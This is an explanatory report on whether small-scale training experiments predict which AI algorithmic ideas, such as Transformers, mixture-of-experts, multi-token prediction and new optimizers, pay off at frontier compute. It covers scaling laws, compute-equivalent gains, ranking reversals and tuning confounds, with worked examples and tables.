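# Whether small-scale experiments reveal which AI algorithmic ideas pay off at frontier scale

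## What it means for an idea to pay off at scale

AI developers try out most new training ideas on small models before large ones. The idea may be a new architecture (the layout of the network), a new optimizer (the rule for updating the network during training), a different mix of training text or a different training procedure. The largest models cost too much to train twice, so developers have to use cheap tests to decide what goes into the expensive run. But an idea's value can depend on the size of the model that uses it. Some ideas gain value as computing power grows, others lose it, and some fail only at full size. How well small experiments distinguish these cases affects how laboratories spend their computing budgets and how fast forecasters think AI could speed up AI research.

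### Training runs and their size

A training run turns a network of random numbers, called parameters, into a working model. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The optimizer then shifts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Researchers score the trained model by its loss on text it did not train on. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. A loss of 2.6 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 7%.

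Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The count includes the forward pass, which makes the prediction, the backward pass, which works out the correction, and the optimizer's step (*SNOO*, 2025). A common rule of thumb is that the total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, 2026). Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2×10^20 FLOP.

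Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask contributors to *ArchSpace*, a public platform for comparing architectures, to train models at five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Such a series of runs of increasing size is called a scaling ladder. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a single chip at full speed would finish the smallest run in about 17 minutes.

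Frontier scale is the training compute of the largest runs at a given date. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. More recently, Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays New York Times numbers that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations, which would take the same H100 about 30,000 years. A frontier run thus uses ten million to a billion times the compute of the tests on Wang and colleagues' ladder. Parekh's figure for GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, is 1.8×10^19, which would now be in the middle of a test ladder. Even a near-frontier experiment, with 1% of the compute of a 10^27 run, takes 10^25 FLOP.

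### What a small test measures

The basic small-scale test is the ablation, in which a researcher swaps or removes one component, retrains the model with everything else fixed, and compares the results. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a model of 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Using a newer version of the simple function inside each layer cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and rescaling the network's internal values before each block instead of after it cut it by a factor of 1.87.

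An ablation measures a component's effect with the other components in place, and the savings do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four such components at once, the product of the separate effects implied a 3.55× loss of efficiency. They measured a loss of 1.33× from fitted curves and 2.7× from individual runs. The gap between those two measurements suggests that such numbers are imprecise.

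Tuning can also distort comparisons between methods. Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step shifts the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into one step). A new method often needs different values from the old one, so a comparison that uses the old method's values for both will favor the old method. Chen and colleagues found that one of their architectural changes had a growing advantage over the standard design as compute increased, but this growing advantage disappeared when they trained it with the standard design's settings. Tuning each method separately solves the problem, but this is practical only for small models. For a single one-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues spent about 1.6×10^22 FLOP searching for good settings, more than ten times the compute needed to train that model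 once.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of several runs, so as to express loss as a function of compute C:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 1.9 for the web text they used. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its level, and the exponent γ sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and 0.067 for the LSTM, the recurrent design that came before it. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19% of a Transformer's reducible loss and 14% of an LSTM's. This difference compounds, so the Transformer's advantage grows with every further factor of ten.

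The curve should show the best a method can do at each compute budget. A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and a bad balance between model size and text makes a good method look poor. For this reason, Wang and colleagues train several model sizes at each budget in the fuller versions of their test.

A change to a method can affect A, which shifts the whole curve, or γ, which changes its slope. Chen and colleagues say the conventional wisdom is that architectural changes affect only A, and they present experiments meant to overturn it. This matters because a change in slope that looks negligible on a small model can dominate at frontier scale.

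### Compute-equivalent gain

Losses are hard to compare directly, because the same drop in loss takes much more compute late in the curve than early. Researchers therefore convert a better loss into the compute it saves. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is 2 at some budget, the new method needs half the compute, and if f is 0.5, it needs twice as much. Chen and colleagues call the same quantity a compute multiplier, and *SNOO* uses the term "compute factors".

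An idea pays off at scale if the gain f at frontier compute is far enough above 1 to outweigh the idea's other drawbacks. Counting FLOP misses some benefits. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some components save little compute but make training more stable, and that others shorten the running time without changing the operation count. The gain is undefined if the new method's loss levels off above the loss the old one reaches, because no amount of compute will let the new method match it.

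When two methods share the same irreducible loss and both follow a scaling law, f has a simple form:

f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/γ_new) · C^(1 − γ_old/γ_new)

If the exponents are equal, f doesn't depend on C and the idea is scale-invariant. Chen and colleagues found that making the standard network deeper and narrower gave a constant gain of about 1.08× from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. If the new method has the larger exponent, f rises with C. In the same experiments, a "boundary operator", which rescales the signal inside the network and adds back an earlier copy of it, gave a gain of 1.12× at 10^18 FLOP and 1.25× at 10^20.

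A smaller exponent makes f fall. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a claim of this sort about data filtering, which means discarding low-quality text before training. According to the claim, filtering helps at small budgets, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

In that last case f passes through 1 as it falls. This is a crossing, where the method that is worse in small runs becomes the better one in large runs. It happens when the constant favors one method and the exponent favors the other, and it can go in either direction. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do harm at small scale but would help at large scale. This is the troubling direction for anyone who screens ideas in small runs, because the screening would discard these algorithms.

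Real gains need not follow the formula. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one historical change in how developers split compute between model size and data brought an advantage that first shrank and then grew. Many forecasts need a single number for algorithmic progress, so they treat f as constant. *GATE* does this and lists it as a limitation.

### A crossing, worked through

Let x be compute divided by 10^18 FLOP. Suppose the old method has a reducible loss of x^−0.05 and the new method 1.05·x^−0.055. At x = 1 the new method is 5% worse, but it improves slightly faster. To find f, set the new method's loss at x/f equal to the old method's at x:

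1.05·(x/f)^−0.055 = x^−0.05

which gives f ≈ 0.412·x^0.091. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies f by about 1.23.

| Compute (FLOP) | Old method, reducible loss | New method, reducible loss | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.41 |
| 10^20 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.63 |
| 10^22 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.95 |
| 10^24 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 1.45 |
| 10^26 | 0.398 | 0.381 | 2.20 |

The curves for the old and new methods cross near 1.7×10^22 FLOP. A researcher who tests only at 10^18 FLOP finds that the new method needs 2.4 times the compute of the old one, and drops it. At 10^26 FLOP, the new method would have saved more than half the compute.

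In a second test at 10^20 FLOP, the new method still loses, but by less, and a researcher who measures both slopes precisely enough can work out that the curves will meet. This requires high precision because the exponents differ by only 0.005. Gundlach and colleagues report confidence intervals of at most ±0.001 on their exponents, and Chen and colleagues report a standard error below 0.001. If each slope in the example were off by 0.001, in opposite directions, with the losses at 10^18 held fixed, the crossing could lie anywhere from about 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and f at 10^26 anywhere from 1.1 to 4.2. The researcher would therefore learn that the idea deserves a larger test, but little about the size of its benefit.

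These intervals describe the scatter of points around a line. They don't account for the possibility that one of the methods had poor hyperparameters, which Gundlach and colleagues consider one of the larger sources of uncertainty in their extrapolation.

### Three separate questions

Arguments over whether small experiments can be trusted often mix up three questions that can have different answers: whether the size of a gain changes with scale, whether the ranking of two methods changes, and whether small runs can predict either change.

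A gain can change greatly with scale without changing which method is ahead. The boundary operator was ahead at every compute budget Chen and colleagues tried, and so was their best method, which adds layers partway through training and whose gain rose from 1.30× at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55× at 10^20. A researcher who tested only at the smallest budget would have kept both ideas but underestimated their value. Scale dependence alone therefore does not prevent small runs from identifying a useful idea. Small runs can even show the trend in its gain, provided the researcher tests at more than one size and tunes each method properly.

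Rankings sometimes reverse even between models far below frontier scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tests how often to repeat a limited stock of training text. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model of 35 million parameters, but at 80 million parameters 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by a sizable 0.139. The paper points out that a ranking flips when the trailing option gains more on the leader between the two model sizes than it trailed by in the small model. Repeating the test on the small model measures the initial gap more precisely, but it can't detect a reversal because it doesn't show how the gap changes with size.

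Prediction is easiest when f is constant, because then one test at any size gives the answer for every size. But Forethought notes that the researcher would have to know beforehand that the gain is constant, and a single test cannot establish that. A gain that changes with scale takes more runs to measure but may be just as regular. The method in the worked example shows no gain in small runs, yet its eventual success can still be predicted from the slopes. Conversely, an idea may show a steady gain on every small model and then fail in the large run because training becomes unstable, and fitting a line to the small runs would not have revealed this.

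The direct evidence on prediction in these studies is encouraging but limited to a short extrapolation. Chen and colleagues fitted their curves up to 10^20 FLOP, then trained their best method with about eight times the compute of their largest fitted run. It did better than predicted, with a loss 0.03 lower. Their reported gain of 1.8× at that scale and their projected gain of 2.7× at 10^25 FLOP both come from comparing two fitted curves.

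Wang and colleagues froze their formulas and predicted the losses of four larger runs, the biggest at about ten times their previous top budget, to within 0.5%. Even errors this small matter when ranking ideas. In the worked example, with an irreducible loss of 1.9, a 0.5% error in total loss at 10^20 FLOP is equivalent to a factor of about 1.4 in compute, more than the boundary operator's gain at that budget. Errors in the same direction would partly cancel when comparing two methods, but the predicted losses were too high for one of Wang and colleagues' two architectures and too low for the other. Both groups stopped at around 10^21 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute that Parekh's figure implies for GPT-6 Astra.

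## Ideas whose gains grow with compute

The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer is the clearest measured case of an idea that became more valuable as compute grew. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer uses an operation called attention to access every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues measured how both designs scale while trying to explain the much larger total gain from better algorithms over about a decade.

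### The missing gains

Ho and colleagues (2024) analyzed hundreds of published language models and concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving roughly every eight months. Their statistical method estimated the total but not each invention's contribution, so Gundlach and colleagues tested the main inventions one at a time on their 3.6-million-parameter Transformer.

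Most of the effects were small. Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position in the text, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. The choice of schedule for lowering the learning rate during training mattered by less than 5%. Replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with the newer optimizer AdamW gave a 1.67× gain, but the gain was this small only when the older optimizer had a batch size and other settings that suited it. The older optimizer did very badly with batch sizes above 128.

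They then compared an LSTM with a Transformer that had all the modern components. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, whereas multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. They explain the gap by analogy with putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved.

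Some improvements were too hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts (a design explained below), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these give about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unaccounted for.

### The widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers

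Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a Transformer about 10^15 FLOP, or one second on an H100 chip. At a stricter target that takes a Transformer roughly thirty times as much compute, the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the Transformer. Extrapolating their fitted curves to 2017 levels of compute, when the Transformer appeared, gives about 77 times.

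The gain grows because the Transformer has a larger exponent. It is proportional to C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.9. The same curves, extrapolated to less compute, meet near 10^13 FLOP, which takes an H100 a hundredth of a second. The Transformer was therefore already ahead at any size a researcher would bother to test. A researcher would have picked the right design from a single small run but greatly underestimated its gain at larger scales.

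To reconstruct the total historical gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. That figure comes from a trend line through notable models and is well below the largest runs of that year. At that budget, the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer gives a 352× gain. The 2022 correction to how developers split compute between model size and data, known as the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, multiplies this by 3.7. The scale-invariant improvements multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total and the Transformer alone for 72%. The total is now 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

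The ICML 2026 abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives a total of 6,930×, about twice the figure in their current text, but the share from scale-dependent changes is close to 90% in both.

The label "scale-invariant" also deserves some caution. Gundlach and colleagues apply it to the smaller architectural changes because a Transformer with four of them reverted had almost the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089 against 0.093. But this difference is well outside their reported error, and a difference of 0.005 was enough to reverse a ranking in the previous section's worked example. If the measured difference is accurate, the modern design's advantage would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between 10^16 FLOP and the 2023 budget. That is small compared with the growth in the Transformer's own advantage, but it is more than most of the individual components gained in the ablations.

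### Why measured progress depends on the reference method

Scale-dependent gains make it hard to say how fast algorithms improve, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts a Transformer with mixture-of-experts and then changes nothing except the amount of compute, which rises every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developer's efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. The same models show no yearly improvement when measured against a Transformer without experts, because they are assumed to have a constant 2× advantage over it.

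The February 2026 post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simpler version. If the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 levels of compute and 10N times as efficient at 2025 levels, a method like Ho and colleagues' records a further tenfold algorithmic gain between those years, even if nobody invented anything in the meantime.

Progress has been much slower for anyone who stays at a small budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved by only about 20× for runs of 10^16 FLOP. Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip density about every two years, would give 32× over ten years. Large developers became thousands of times more efficient with the same inventions, mostly by scaling up a design that everyone already had.

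### How much weight the study can bear

The study that warns against judging ideas at small scale tested only small models itself. Its Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and its LSTMs at most 20.5 million. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI makes this criticism in its Gradient Updates newsletter and adds that the scale dependence may itself change with scale, in which case an exponent that fits at 10^16 FLOP might not hold at 10^22 FLOP.

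The result depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents, which is only 0.026. Gundlach and colleagues varied this gap by 25% in each direction. When they kept the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the reconstructed total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the constant A fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first test is fairer, because changing the slope while keeping A fixed also changes the predicted losses of models they trained. But even its range is wide, so the close match with the literature's 22,000× is weak evidence for the exact reconstruction.

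Changing the gap by 0.001, about the size of the reported error, would change the total by only around 40%. Poor tuning of the LSTMs is the bigger risk, especially at larger sizes, where it would make their curve too flat.

For each design, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, in short runs with 5% of the usual number of tokens, and fitted a trend for how the best rate changes as models grow. They also tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse at every size, and LSTMs with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout raised one LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

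But they did not repeat a full search over all settings at every size, and they concede that a better recipe could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Poor settings have exaggerated a gap before. Researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent was far inferior for training Transformers, until someone found settings that removed most of the difference. The experiments may also understate the Transformer's advantage, because all the models trained on sequences of 128 tokens, which leaves a Transformer little room to benefit from looking far back in a text.

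Evidence from speech and translation is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, who also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs. But they also cite Bansal and colleagues (2022), who compared several architectures for machine translation, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, and found little difference in how loss falls as training data grows. Bansal and colleagues measured the exponent for data rather than compute, but their finding still makes the LSTM result look less like a general rule about architectures.

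The study also leaves out most of the improvements developers have made to their data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets because losses measured on different datasets aren't comparable. Their 3× figure for data comes from the literature, where one group claims 10× for a new dataset. Epoch AI suspects that data explains much of the progress that earlier studies credited to algorithms. It notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by an architecture whose advantage grows with scale.

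A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests what may be missing. Matching the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, cost about 600 times less seven years later. The post tentatively splits this into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the software to the chips and 8× from better data. These are guesses, and they concern scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, where curated data probably helps more than it does for loss. The 88% is a share of only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, so it leaves open how much of all AI progress depends on scale.

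### Mixture-of-experts and the choice of what to hold fixed

In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part of a layer, which holds most of the parameters, with many parallel networks called experts. A small router network selects a few experts for each token, and only those experts process it. Developers can therefore add parameters with almost no increase in compute per token. The parameters that a token uses are called active parameters.

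Whether this advantage grows or fades with scale has had opposite answers. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer, using three different routing methods. Experts lowered the loss at every size they tried, but by less in larger models. They described this with the formula

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

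where N is the size of the equivalent dense model and E the number of experts, with a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts. The benefit of adding experts depends on b + c·log N. Since b is negative and c positive, this quantity approaches zero as N grows, and the benefit disappears. With the coefficients for their best routing method, doubling the number of experts cuts loss by about 3% at 10 million parameters and 2% at one billion. The benefit runs out at 937 billion parameters for that method, and at 85 and 83 billion for the two others.

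Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens regardless of its size, and they expected the cutoffs to rise with more tokens. A model with 15 million parameters gets almost 9,000 tokens per parameter from that amount, but one with 937 billion would get only 0.14. The usual recommendation for dense models is about 20. The larger model would need more text much more than it would need more parameters, and experts mainly add parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models, and only Clark and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed.

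Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied it, from 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts. Earlier designs made each expert as large as the feed-forward part it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues split each one into G smaller experts and sent every token to G times as many, which gives the router a finer choice while the active parameters stay the same. Their formula is

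L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the total number of parameters, D the number of tokens and c the irreducible loss. When they chose the best model size, amount of text and expert size for each budget, the gain over a dense model grew with compute. It was 20× at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40× beyond 10^25.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier projection to its fixed training length and fixed expert size. They argue that with a fixed amount of text, models eventually become so undertrained as they grow that the dense design wins. Their own coefficients contradict this for 130 billion tokens. The data term b/D^β adds about 0.72 to the predicted loss for mixture-of-experts models and 1.04 for dense models, while the parameter term never favors a dense model with the same active parameters by more than about 0.05. Their formulas therefore predict that mixture-of-experts stays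 ahead at every size, even under Clark and colleagues' conditions.

So the fixed token count is probably only part of the explanation. The two groups also used different routers, and Clark and colleagues put experts in only every other layer. Their formula also has no term for irreducible loss. If part of the loss can't be removed, any method's percentage improvement in total loss will shrink as models get better, even when the method keeps saving the same share of compute. Without that term, the formula could make the method's benefit appear to fade.

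The 20× and 40× figures also need caution. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with at most 85 million active parameters, and by the usual rule of thumb none of their runs used much more than 2×10^19 FLOP, so even the 20× figure is extrapolated. They also used the same maximum learning rate, 0.0002, for dense and mixture-of-experts models of every size, which could have hurt the dense models' performance and inflated the gain.

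Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group addressed the tuning problem in *Towards Greater Leverage* by fitting separate rules for dense and mixture-of-experts models. These rules covered the learning rate, the batch size and the balance between model size and data. The learning rates they searched ran from about 0.0005 to 0.002, all well above Krajewski and colleagues' value. At large budgets, the best rates were slightly lower for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones. Across more than 300 trained models, they too found that the gain grows with compute. It also grows as the share of experts in use falls.

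They then tested their formula, which was fitted to runs of at most 3×10^20 FLOP and predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. Its run used around 5×10^21 FLOP, about 17 times the largest run used to fit the formula. Although a single pair of models can't confirm how fast the gain grows with compute, it does confirm the size of the gain at that scale, as predicted from the smaller runs.

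| Study | Training text | Size of experts | Gain over dense models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 130 billion tokens for every model | Fixed | Shrinks, and ends between 83 and 937 billion parameters |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Varied, then chosen for each budget | Varied | Grows from 20× at 10^20 FLOP to over 40× beyond 10^25, both extrapolated |
| Tian and colleagues | Increased with the budget | Varied | Grows, with about 7× confirmed near 10^22 FLOP |

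The best settings inside a mixture-of-experts model can also shift with scale. Tian and colleagues tested shared experts, which process every token. Making 16.7% of the active experts shared worked best up to about 10^20 FLOP, and 8.3% was better above that. The best number of dense layers rose from zero at 10^18 FLOP to two or three out of 60 at 3×10^20 FLOP. Both effects were small, but settings copied from the smallest runs would have been slightly wrong for the larger ones.

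The two studies recommend similar expert sizes in the range where both have data, once their different definitions of G are accounted for. Tian and colleagues found the best value of G to be around 12 at every budget, which is about 24 in Krajewski and colleagues' definition. Krajewski and colleagues recommend 16 near 10^20 FLOP. The studies differ at larger budgets, where Krajewski and colleagues' formula gives 64.

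The historical reconstruction treats mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain. Forethought argues from the two later studies that this understates both the gain and how much it depends on scale. The reconstruction's 2.6× gain from scale-invariant improvements appears to include this 2×. If so, replacing the 2× with a scale-dependent 7× would raise the total gain from 3,360× to about 11,800×, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%.

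Gundlach and colleagues based their low estimate on several comparisons that put the gain at 2× or less, one of them with vision models, and they assumed a fixed number of experts. Tian and colleagues found that the gain rises when a smaller share of experts is active, which may explain part of the difference. In that case, mixture-of-experts has no single gain, and forecasters have to specify how many experts the developer uses at each budget.

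### Multi-token prediction

The Transformer and mixture-of-experts were both ahead in small runs. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at each position instead of only the next one, is harder to screen at small scale. Gloeckle and colleagues (2024) trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code and reported that the method made the smaller models worse at programming problems and the larger ones better.

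Later work supports the benefit for large models but suggests that the size at which the method starts to help depends partly on how researchers introduce it. DeepSeek used a version of the method in DeepSeek-V3 and reported better results on most benchmarks in tests at two large model sizes. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025) confirmed that small models struggle with the task, but found that they could benefit if training started with ordinary next-token prediction and gradually added more tokens to predict.

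## Ideas whose gains shrink, vanish or reverse

Some ideas look good in small models and bad in large ones, the reverse of what can happen with multi-token prediction. There are at least three reasons for this, and they call for different tests. Sometimes the gain never existed, because researchers compared the new method with a badly tuned baseline. Sometimes the gain is real but shrinks as models grow. And sometimes the gain holds until a large or long training run breaks down.

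### Gains that were never there

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt many of these changes in one codebase (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). They gave each variant the same hyperparameters and roughly the same number of parameters or operations as a standard model with 223 million parameters. Most changes made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using. The last group suggests that some published gains depended on the details of one implementation. The team also asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

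A shared recipe favors the standard model it was developed for. Narang and colleagues examined this with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the standard model, and they tried 25 other configurations to close the gap. According to *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 23 of the 25 still underperformed.

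The positive results from 2021 have held up. In careful tests on a small model, Narang and colleagues found gains from mixture-of-experts, RMS normalization (a simpler way of rescaling the network's values) and SwiGLU (a version of the function inside each layer that multiplies two projections of the same input). SwiGLU and RMS normalization are now standard in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and developers use them in models more than a thousand times larger than the one tested. The negative results are harder to check, because few developers have trained large models with the rejected ideas.

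Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. They tested each in a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs with different random seeds scored 48.2, 48.2 and 48.5, so any gain below about half a point could be luck. Six changes looked better than the baseline, six looked worse and seven were indistinguishable. After a correction for having run 19 tests, only two of the six improvements remained: Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its values.

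Even two may be too many, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise and the correction treats that estimate as exact. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times and compared the two sets of runs directly. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 0.0053, or 0.10 after multiplying by the number of tests.

In optimizer research, poor settings had mostly hurt the baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced a common set of AdamW settings to the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For a model with 100 million parameters, this recipe uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. The best value in one of their small-scale experiments was 0.008, about 13 times as high. Several papers that claimed a 2× speed-up for a new optimizer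 had used the GPT-3 recipe in their comparisons.

Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. To measure speed, they fitted AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach each optimizer's loss. No speedup over AdamW exceeded about 1.4×, although published claims ran to 2× and in one case 3×. Soap, whose inventors had tuned the baseline separately, came closest to its advertised speedup of 1.4×.

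Tuning the baseline's learning rate does not always make a comparison fair. The original experiments with the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but the code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia in models below half a billion parameters. They also found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls toward the end of training, so the optimizer that is ahead partway through a run may not finish ahead.

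Careful studies still disagree about which optimizers are fastest. Wen and colleagues found Muon among the fastest, but a concurrent comparison by Semenov and colleagues ranked it below AdEMAMix and Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Large runs need large batches because they spread each step over many chips, so the tests with larger batches are probably the better guide to them.

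A better small test would have exposed the false optimizer gains without a larger model. It would have needed separate tuning for each method, a comparison at the end of training and repeated runs to measure the noise. Separate tuning and repetition multiply the number of runs, which may be why so many papers skipped them.

### Gains that fall with size

Some optimizers still beat AdamW in the smallest models after fair tuning. The best of them, including Muon, Soap and Kron, transform the corrections to a layer together, as a matrix, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the speed-up over AdamW reached 1.4× at 130 million parameters, then fell to about 1.3× at 300 and 520 million and about 1.1× at 1.2 billion.

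At 1.2 billion parameters, almost none of the speed-up may remain. It is measured in tokens, and these optimizers also need extra computation at each step, which a good implementation can keep under 10%. The Muon model showed no benefit on the benchmarks either, averaging 67.0 against 67.2 for the AdamW model. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that at 7 billion parameters Muon will have a slightly higher final loss than AdamW.

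That prediction is less certain than the measured decline. Wen and colleagues extrapolated Muon's best settings at 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models, and they checked this method with a full search at that size only for AdamW. A slightly wrong learning rate could explain part of the missing speed-up. The prediction also assumes about 20 training tokens per parameter. Many production models train on far more, and for a given model size the advantage of these optimizers grew with more text.

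The Chinese company Moonshot AI nevertheless trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with a variant of Muon called MuonClip. Wen and colleagues name Kimi K2 as the notable exception to the industry's preference for AdamW. The run shows that Muon can work at scale, but it gives little evidence of how much compute Muon saved, because nobody trains a model of that size twice to compare optimizers. Muon also stores one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two, so a laboratory might choose it to save memory even if it didn't lower the loss.

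An earlier Moonshot paper claimed a 2× speed-up for Muon. Wen and colleagues criticize it for using the same learning rate and other settings for Muon and AdamW, and for comparing unfinished runs. If they are right, the two results are compatible: Muon is usable at every size tried so far, but its advantage over a well-tuned AdamW is small, and possibly zero, in large models.

The broadest evidence on how architectures' rankings change with scale comes from Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained ten architectures at up to five sizes, from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, for the same number of steps on the same text. The table gives the loss for the standard Transformer and three alternatives. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search. The gated version uses a function similar to SwiGLU. The Performer replaces attention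 with an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

| Approximate size of the standard model | Standard | Evolved | Gated | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 2.88 |
| 60 million | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| 220 million | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 2.23 |
| 740 million | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 2.16 |
| 3 billion | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.49 | not trained |

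The Evolved Transformer beat the standard model only at the smallest size. Differences of 0.02 could be noise, but the 0.06 gap at the largest size is less likely to be. A second test at 60 million parameters would already have raised doubts. The Performer was not ahead at any size, and it improved by only 3% between 220 and 740 million parameters, compared with 8% for the standard model. A researcher comparing losses at any small size would have rejected it unless they expected it to catch up.

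The standard Transformer improved most steeply with scale of all ten designs. Tay and colleagues therefore advise caution about using an architecture that drastically changes attention for an expensive run. However, their training recipe closely followed one developed for a standard Transformer, which may explain part of the standard Transformer's advantage.

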